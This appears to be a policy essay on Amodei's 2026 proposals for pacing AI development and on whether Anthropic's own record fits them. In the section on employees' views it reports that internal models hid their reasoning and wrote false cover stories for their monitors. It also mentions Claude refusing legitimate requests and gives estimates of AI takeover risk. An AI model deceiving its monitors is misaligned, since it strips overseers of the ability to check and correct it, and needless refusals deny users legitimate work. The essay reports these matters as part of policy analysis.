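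Some of this was consistent with the framework Anthropic had proposed in June, which included going to court as one option for enforcement. The draft took its damage thresholds from California law. Hashim also thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in how it handles company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

On other points the draft was weaker than the framework. In June Anthropic had suggested exploring licenses for evaluators and would have let the agency act when an evaluation was inadequate, even if no catastrophe was imminent. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* reported that Anthropic had also urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one. The framework defined "rigorous" as at least as strong as the strongest measures it proposed, and the October draft didn't meet that standard.

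The draft would have done almost nothing to slow development. Its power over how a model is used might have covered use inside a company, which the June essay's proposal did not clearly do. But when a company uses one model to build a better one, the main danger comes from the better one, which doesn't exist yet, so Commerce would have had great difficulty proving that the danger was imminent.

Anthropic at first defended the draft. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei has since said that he hadn't read the text and that his team went beyond its intended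 task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. The draft is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic was willing to offer Congress than of what Amodei thinks the law should be.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of Cimino's statement. Cimino agreed that the bar for blocking a model can't be so high that the government never uses the power, and thought it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds. Mowshowitz wasn't satisfied. He wants the government to be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it in court afterward, because some mistakes with frontier AI could be permanent.

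Anthropic has reason to fear a government that can act first, given the Commerce Department's order in June about foreign nationals. But the June framework had already suggested a sensible compromise, in which an agency facing an imminent catastrophe could issue a temporary order that would lapse unless a court upheld it.

### A speed limit

In September Amodei asked AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He added that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is one difficulty, since it generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Cimino said in October that ideas like these were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into law.

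The November essay goes much further. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei as wanting the government to be able to block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as commercial releases. That closes the gap in the June proposal. He also wants government agencies, or outside organizations they license, to test the models, and he wants decisions to follow a defined administrative process. He writes that federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could set stricter rules in most areas. These positions answer most of the complaints about the October draft.

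Two of the five principles directly address pace. One would make a company wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and the other would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Noah Smith, introducing the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* on his blog, called the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the pacing debate. Parekh reports that Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. Anthropic's own wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

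A rough calculation shows how much difference the wait would make. During a wait of w days, researchers have to keep using the previous model. If the new one would make them k times as fast, they get through only as much work as they could have done in w/k days with the new model. The wait therefore costs them:

delay = w × (1 − 1/k)

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
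|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

So the limit would do little to slow development while each new model is only somewhat more useful than the last, but it would slow development more as AI takes over research. It would also cap how often AI can improve itself. If developers had to wait 90 days before using each model to build its successor, the cycle could repeat at most four times a year, however capable the models became. With a 14-day wait, it could repeat up to 26 times.

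The United States could keep its lead for a while despite these delays. If American companies would otherwise produce a new generation of models every six months, a 30-day delay to each one would set them back about 50 days a year. A seven-month lead would then last about four years, assuming Chinese companies produced a new generation every six months. With 60-day delays, it would last a little over two years.

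Whether the laws would slow development depends largely on how they are drafted. A company could try to avoid triggering a rule about "significantly greater capabilities" by improving its models in many small steps. It could also use an unfinished model for research and declare its training complete much later. Evaluators inside the company might notice both tactics, which is a good reason to pass the five principles together.

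The limit on the whole industry's progress could matter even more, but Amodei hasn't given a number for it. In Parekh's summary, a company could not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. If regulators set the thresholds well above what companies can build today, the rule would have no effect for years. If they set them just above the current frontier and demanded strong evidence of safety, the rule could amount to a pause, which Amodei says he doesn't want.

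In November, the essays outlined the common legal framework that the buffer needs. Amodei's reason for it was that a single company that broke ranks could endanger the public even if most of the others operated safely. But nobody has published a bill that would carry out the five principles, and passing one will be hard. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

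### Faster medicine and military AI

Amodei doesn't want to slow every use of AI. In June he wrote that, in areas such as medicine, he worried more about regulators delaying progress than about them missing important risks. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulation. He wants the Food and Drug Administration and its European counterpart to prepare standards for accepting AI predictions in place of some experiments, including some animal tests, and to consider more radical ways of approving treatments that clearly work.

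These reforms would have little effect on the pace of AI, but they would reduce the harm from slowing it. Amodei's most personal objection to delay is that people die waiting for cures. If better rules cut two years from a new drug's approval, patients could get it a year earlier than under current rules, even if AI took a year longer to discover it.

Amodei's military proposals are more likely to speed up AI development. He wants the coalition of democracies to produce enough AI-powered drones and AI cyberdefenses, and to have enough computing power for classified work. Government orders on that scale would give AI companies more money and another reason to hurry. He would also ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement, and suggests that courts or a legal review panel might control an off switch for those that armies use abroad. These limits would protect people from their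 own governments, but they wouldn't affect how quickly companies develop better models.

### Sorting the proposals

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed within a country. This definition is a useful test because it excludes rules that change when customers get a model but not when it is developed. The table applies the test to the main domestic proposals.

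| Proposal | Likely effect on pace | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's similar SB 315 | Produces information | Companies already did most of what these laws require |
| Testing and power to block deployment, June 2026 | Delays release | No remedy applies to training |
| Draft bill, October 2026 | Delays release, rarely | Commerce must prove an imminent catastrophe in court |
| Risk assessments and embedded evaluators | Produces information | They slow nothing themselves but make other limits enforceable |
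| Power to block training and internal use, November 2026 | Slows development | Depends on the government being willing to use it |
| 60- to 90-day wait before AI improves AI | Slows development | The effect grows as AI does more of the research |
| Limit on the industry's rate of progress | Slows development | Depends on thresholds nobody has set |
| Faster medical approval | None | It speeds up the benefits of AI, not AI itself |
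| Military use of AI | None, or speeds it up | Government orders pay for more development |
| Wage insurance and other help for workers | None | It slows job losses, not research |

Every proposal in the table that would clearly slow development dates from September 2026 or later. In the essays up to June, Amodei argues for gaining time over China but proposes no domestic law to make companies use that time for safety.

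### Too little, or too early

Mowshowitz thinks Amodei still asks for too little. Discussing the November essay, he agrees with Amodei about state laws and about keeping AI companies liable for the harm they cause, but calls the safety standard that Anthropic wants rivals to match "woefully inadequate". He also objects to the assumption behind Amodei's proposals that careful operation and moderate caution can make the risk acceptably small. If that assumption is wrong, a 90-day wait won't be enough to keep people safe.

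Amodei answers in the June essay that laws written too early tend to regulate the wrong things. He draws on Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety policy. When the company set itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, requirements that mattered very little could take up 95% of its compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. A law is much harder to change than a company's own policy. He allows that stronger measures may become necessary, perhaps quite soon, if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

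This is a good argument against detailed rules for dangers that nobody understands yet, but a less convincing one for delaying limits on speed. Lawmakers can impose a waiting period without predicting which danger will appear first, and it gives researchers time to find out. Amodei also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't foresee what a technology will do until it is too late to manage it easily. He uses it to explain why early regulation is difficult, but it is also a reason not to wait. In June he worried that even the measures governments were starting to take were at least a year behind the technology.

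Congress could guard against both mistakes by passing a law now and letting an agency adjust the details. Under the June framework, an agency would have reviewed which developers the rules covered at least once a year, and might have written further rules as AI advanced. The October draft that Anthropic offered Congress was the kind of rigid law Amodei warned against. According to Hashim, it never allowed the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

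## Whether Anthropic's own conduct fits the essays

Until Congress passes a law on pacing, each American company decides for itself how much of its lead to give up. Anthropic's record is therefore the best evidence of how a company near the front behaves when it accepts Amodei's reasoning.

### Why a worried company builds AI

In the January 2026 essay, Amodei writes that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast". This alone shows only that staying out would achieve little. To justify being at the front, a careful company also has to avoid speeding up the race much, make its rivals behave better, and slow down when it matters most. Amodei never lists these conditions together, but his case for Anthropic depends on them.

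These conditions are hard to satisfy all at once. Suppose a company is L months ahead of its rivals, who would have reached the same point L months later without it. The company has then brought the technology forward by L months, which is also the most time it can spend on safety before a rival overtakes it. Even if it spends the whole lead on safety, powerful AI arrives no later than it would have without the company. The company can still gain L months in which only careful people have the dangerous model, which could be very valuable. But if its presence also makes rivals hurry, the world has less time overall.

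Anthropic at first tried not to speed up AI development. In 2022 it kept a working version of Claude private, but OpenAI started the AI boom anyway by releasing ChatGPT that November. The next year, in *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic said it generally didn't publish its capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up AI progress.

Now that Anthropic is one of the leaders, it is harder to argue that it does little to speed up the race. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The companies can use this extra revenue to buy more chips. Some of Anthropic's customers would otherwise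 have bought from OpenAI, but it is hard to believe that none of Anthropic's revenue is new to the industry.

### A race to the top

Rivals have adopted some of Anthropic's precautions, as Amodei hoped. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that this doesn't prove Anthropic caused the change, since all the companies faced the same pressure from regulators.

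Classifiers are a better example because they cost money. These are separate programs that block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon, and they account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. Amodei writes that some other companies have adopted them too, but he worries that companies will drop them to save money, since no law requires them.

Anthropic's refusals have had less effect on rivals. In February 2026, Anthropic would not let the Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department cut its use of Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics say its agreement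 allows a wide range of military uses.

By August OpenAI was being more cautious than Anthropic. It slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that in the same week Anthropic published a 186-page risk report, which said its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the report's safeguards. In September other companies were again following Anthropic's lead. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that the heads of other large AI companies had backed Amodei's call for a slower pace within two days.

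So Anthropic probably does influence its rivals, mostly on measures that require little sacrifice from them. None of these episodes shows that a company has to be in the lead to have such influence, or that the influence makes up for how much the company speeds up the race.

### The money

In the September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* describes a pattern in which both companies issue warnings, then release bigger models and file to sell shares. On 1 September, 11 days before Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic released updated models meant to address customers' complaints about cost, data sharing and Claude's refusals of legitimate requests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasts this release with OpenAI's decision to limit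 Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first.

Fixing needless refusals isn't reckless, and a company can want both customers and safety, but those goals conflict when safety takes time. If revenue grows tenfold a year, six months without growth leaves a company with less than a third of the revenue it would otherwise have had. Anthropic's chips, salaries and share price all depend on that revenue. This can affect decisions even if everyone at the company is sincere, because they can see how much revenue a delay would lose even when the evidence of danger is unclear.

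Anthropic can reply that it gave up Pentagon business on principle, that it is a public benefit corporation whose directors may weigh its mission against profit, and that its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge makes personal greed a poor explanation for the company's conduct, but it doesn't remove the pressure to grow, since the donations will also be larger if the company does well.

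### Wanting to go slower

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that a somewhat slower pace would be better for society. Amodei, on the same panel, said he would prefer that too, but repeated his doubt that anyone could enforce an agreement with rivals abroad. He said that if America stopped selling chips to China, the pace would be up to him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out.

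This was an optimistic description of the competition inside America, since it left out OpenAI, xAI and Meta. It also made Anthropic's restraint depend on a decision by the American government, which was moving in the opposite direction on chips that week.

The January essay came out six days later, and several people more worried than Amodei about losing control of AI read it as a decision to keep racing. Mowshowitz wrote that Amodei "essentially affirms his commitment to racing", and said he broadly agreed with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. He also complained that Amodei didn't even discuss building the capacity to slow down later if needed.

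Ryan Greenblatt, whose response Mowshowitz also endorsed, agreed with the core message that AI is extremely dangerous. But he objected that Amodei strongly implied Anthropic had the problem under control and could go ahead with a small buffer without imposing an unreasonable risk. As in his 2025 estimates, Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at around 20% even if Anthropic had a three-month lead. He thought a lead of two or three years, used well, would substantially lower the risk, but he didn't expect that to happen.

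Greenblatt's reading is a little harsh. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that "the only solution is legislation" when discussing the danger of AI acting on its own, so he probably didn't think one careful company was enough. But he didn't say how much risk would remain if the legislation never came and Anthropic carried on anyway.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It made this promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels, much as laboratories sort dangerous germs. Two of its later rewrites of the policy are relevant here.

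| Version | If models outran the safeguards | How rivals' behavior mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic would pause training | It could loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic would restrict the model, and pause training if necessary | It might lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same danger level without equivalent ones |
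| 3.0, February 2026 | No automatic pause | It would delay if it judged that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant |

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the 2026 change. Its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a line. Governments had done much less than it had hoped. And a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards, such as security against a determined foreign government. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while competitors went ahead. Amodei had hinted at some of this four weeks earlier in a footnote to the January essay, writing that lines Anthropic had drawn in advance sometimes "turn out to be silly in retrospect".

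Unclear tests and unattainable security are good reasons to rewrite a rule. The argument about competitors is more troubling, because it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A promise to pause alone is worth making only if the company will keep it while others carry on. Anthropic weakened its commitment to slow down on the grounds that others will build powerful AI anyway.

The new condition is also least likely to require a delay when the race is closest. If another company is a month behind, Anthropic can decide that it isn't really leading and has no duty to delay, however dangerous its models are. It has to delay if it is a year ahead, when it would give up little by waiting.

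Anthropic also promised regular risk reports and more outside review, which have been useful. As far as outsiders know, it never paused training under the old rule, so dropping the rule didn't immediately speed anything up. The change didn't use Anthropic's lead for either care or speed, but it removed the clearest commitment to care that anyone could have held the company to.

### Holding models back

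In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to sell it to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to a group of large technology companies and about 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic said that its scaling policy had not required the restriction.

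This is a good example of a company using its lead to be careful. Anthropic gave up sales, at least for a while, and people defending computers against misuse got more time. That time was useful only because nobody else had an equally capable model on the market. But it didn't slow the development of the next model, and Anthropic's own staff had been using Mythos Preview since February.

The August risk report described a stronger system called "Model 2", which Anthropic had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was using both Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agent work and producing data. Anthropic said it routinely trains experimental models that it never intends to sell, so it may not have held this one back as a precaution. But giving its own researchers a better assistant that customers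 can't use is closer to using a lead to speed up than to slow down.

### Twice as fast

The strongest evidence about Anthropic's pace comes from METR. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company from August to October, interviewing employees about 15 times and studying internal data.

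Anthropic has its own version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving around twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 times when it included models from every developer. That suggests Anthropic may have sped up more than the rest of the field, which would count against the claim that it does little to speed up AI development. But METR also offers more mundane explanations. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

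METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If so, withholding it was responsible and consistent with what the company said in 2023. But Anthropic's reason also implies that it has found ways to go faster that its rivals haven't, which makes it less likely that they would have reached the same point nearly as fast without Anthropic.

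This is the clearest case of a company using its position to go faster. But most of the year METR measured came before Amodei's September essay, so the estimate can't show whether Anthropic has slowed down since. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

### Crossing its own line

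Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Its February risk report argued that the danger from automated research was low. METR (2026) reviewed this argument in May and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions.

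In November, METR's staff assessed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which METR calls an early warning.

Five days later, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. If METR's suspicion is right, the warning came almost four months late. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made nearly eight months' worth of progress in that time.

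Now that Anthropic has met the threshold, the policy it adopted in February requires it to explain in its risk reports how it is keeping the danger acceptable, but not to stop or slow down. At a similar threshold, the 2024 version would have required it to put stronger safeguards in place, and to pause training if they weren't ready. Anthropic's statement therefore gave investors and governments useful information, but making it was neither a precaution nor a way to move faster.

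Amodei announced the short delay in training 20 days later, in his November essay. That delay is the clearest example of Anthropic giving up some of its speed for safety, though Lifland estimates that it amounts to only a few days.

### What employees think

Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. In tests, the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Sources said the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One unreleased version of Claude had helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

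Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and she often describes the two companies together, so it isn't clear how much of this applies to Anthropic. Holding back a model that nobody can control shows care for the public, but a company that keeps using that model to build a more capable one is also racing. The report doesn't establish whether Anthropic is mostly being careful or mostly racing. It does suggest that Greenblatt guessed correctly in January that many of Anthropic's safety staff didn't believe the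 company was handling the situation adequately.

Some employees have said so under their own names. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He also said, as quoted by Fortune (2026), that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them toward better behavior. Also in September, Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

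Others have left Anthropic. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that a safety researcher resigned in February, partly to write poetry. Jacob Coxon, who quit in September, warned more directly that AI could cause human extinction. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and gambling with people's lives, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei published his call for a slower pace a few days later. The timing doesn't show that Coxon changed Amodei's mind, and Amodei gives other reasons.

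Coxon's objection would stand even if Amodei were right about China, because someone can believe that others will build a dangerous technology and still refuse to help build it. Marks describes the same pressures but has stayed, presumably because he thinks he can do more good from inside. That reasoning applies the participation argument to one person's career and has the same weakness, since almost anyone at any AI company could use it.

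### What a company's behavior can prove

Most of the arguments in the essays are true or false regardless of what Anthropic does. Whether Amodei is a hypocrite has no bearing on whether Chinese companies would continue during an American pause, whether export controls lengthen the American lead, or whether inspectors could count chips. Neither Anthropic's revenue nor a long pause by the company would settle whether his view of China is correct.

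The case for Anthropic's own participation is different because it includes a prediction about what Anthropic will do, so the company's record is direct evidence, though limited so far. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% estimate that Anthropic would accept a long delay at the critical moment. Suppose also that a company that would accept one had a 30% chance of having done so already, and a company that wouldn't had a 5% chance. The lack of a long delay so far should then lower the reader's estimate to about 42%. Anthropic can always say that the critical moment hasn't come. The weakened promise should probably count for more than the lack of a delay, because Anthropic changed it for a reason that will still apply at that moment.

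Anthropic's record also matters because Amodei often asks readers to rely on his judgment. Much of the evidence for his optimism about steering AI is inside his company. When METR finds that a risk report doesn't support its conclusion, or that a warning may have come late, outsiders have some reason to trust that judgment less. But they know about both problems because Anthropic gave METR access and allowed it to publish its criticism, which is a reason to trust the company more.

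Anthropic could make its intentions much easier to test by setting the terms of its own pause in advance, as Favaro and Clark said a credible pause requires. The trigger could be a particular rate of acceleration, as measured by METR. Anthropic would also have to promise to keep to these terms even if OpenAI was only a month behind.
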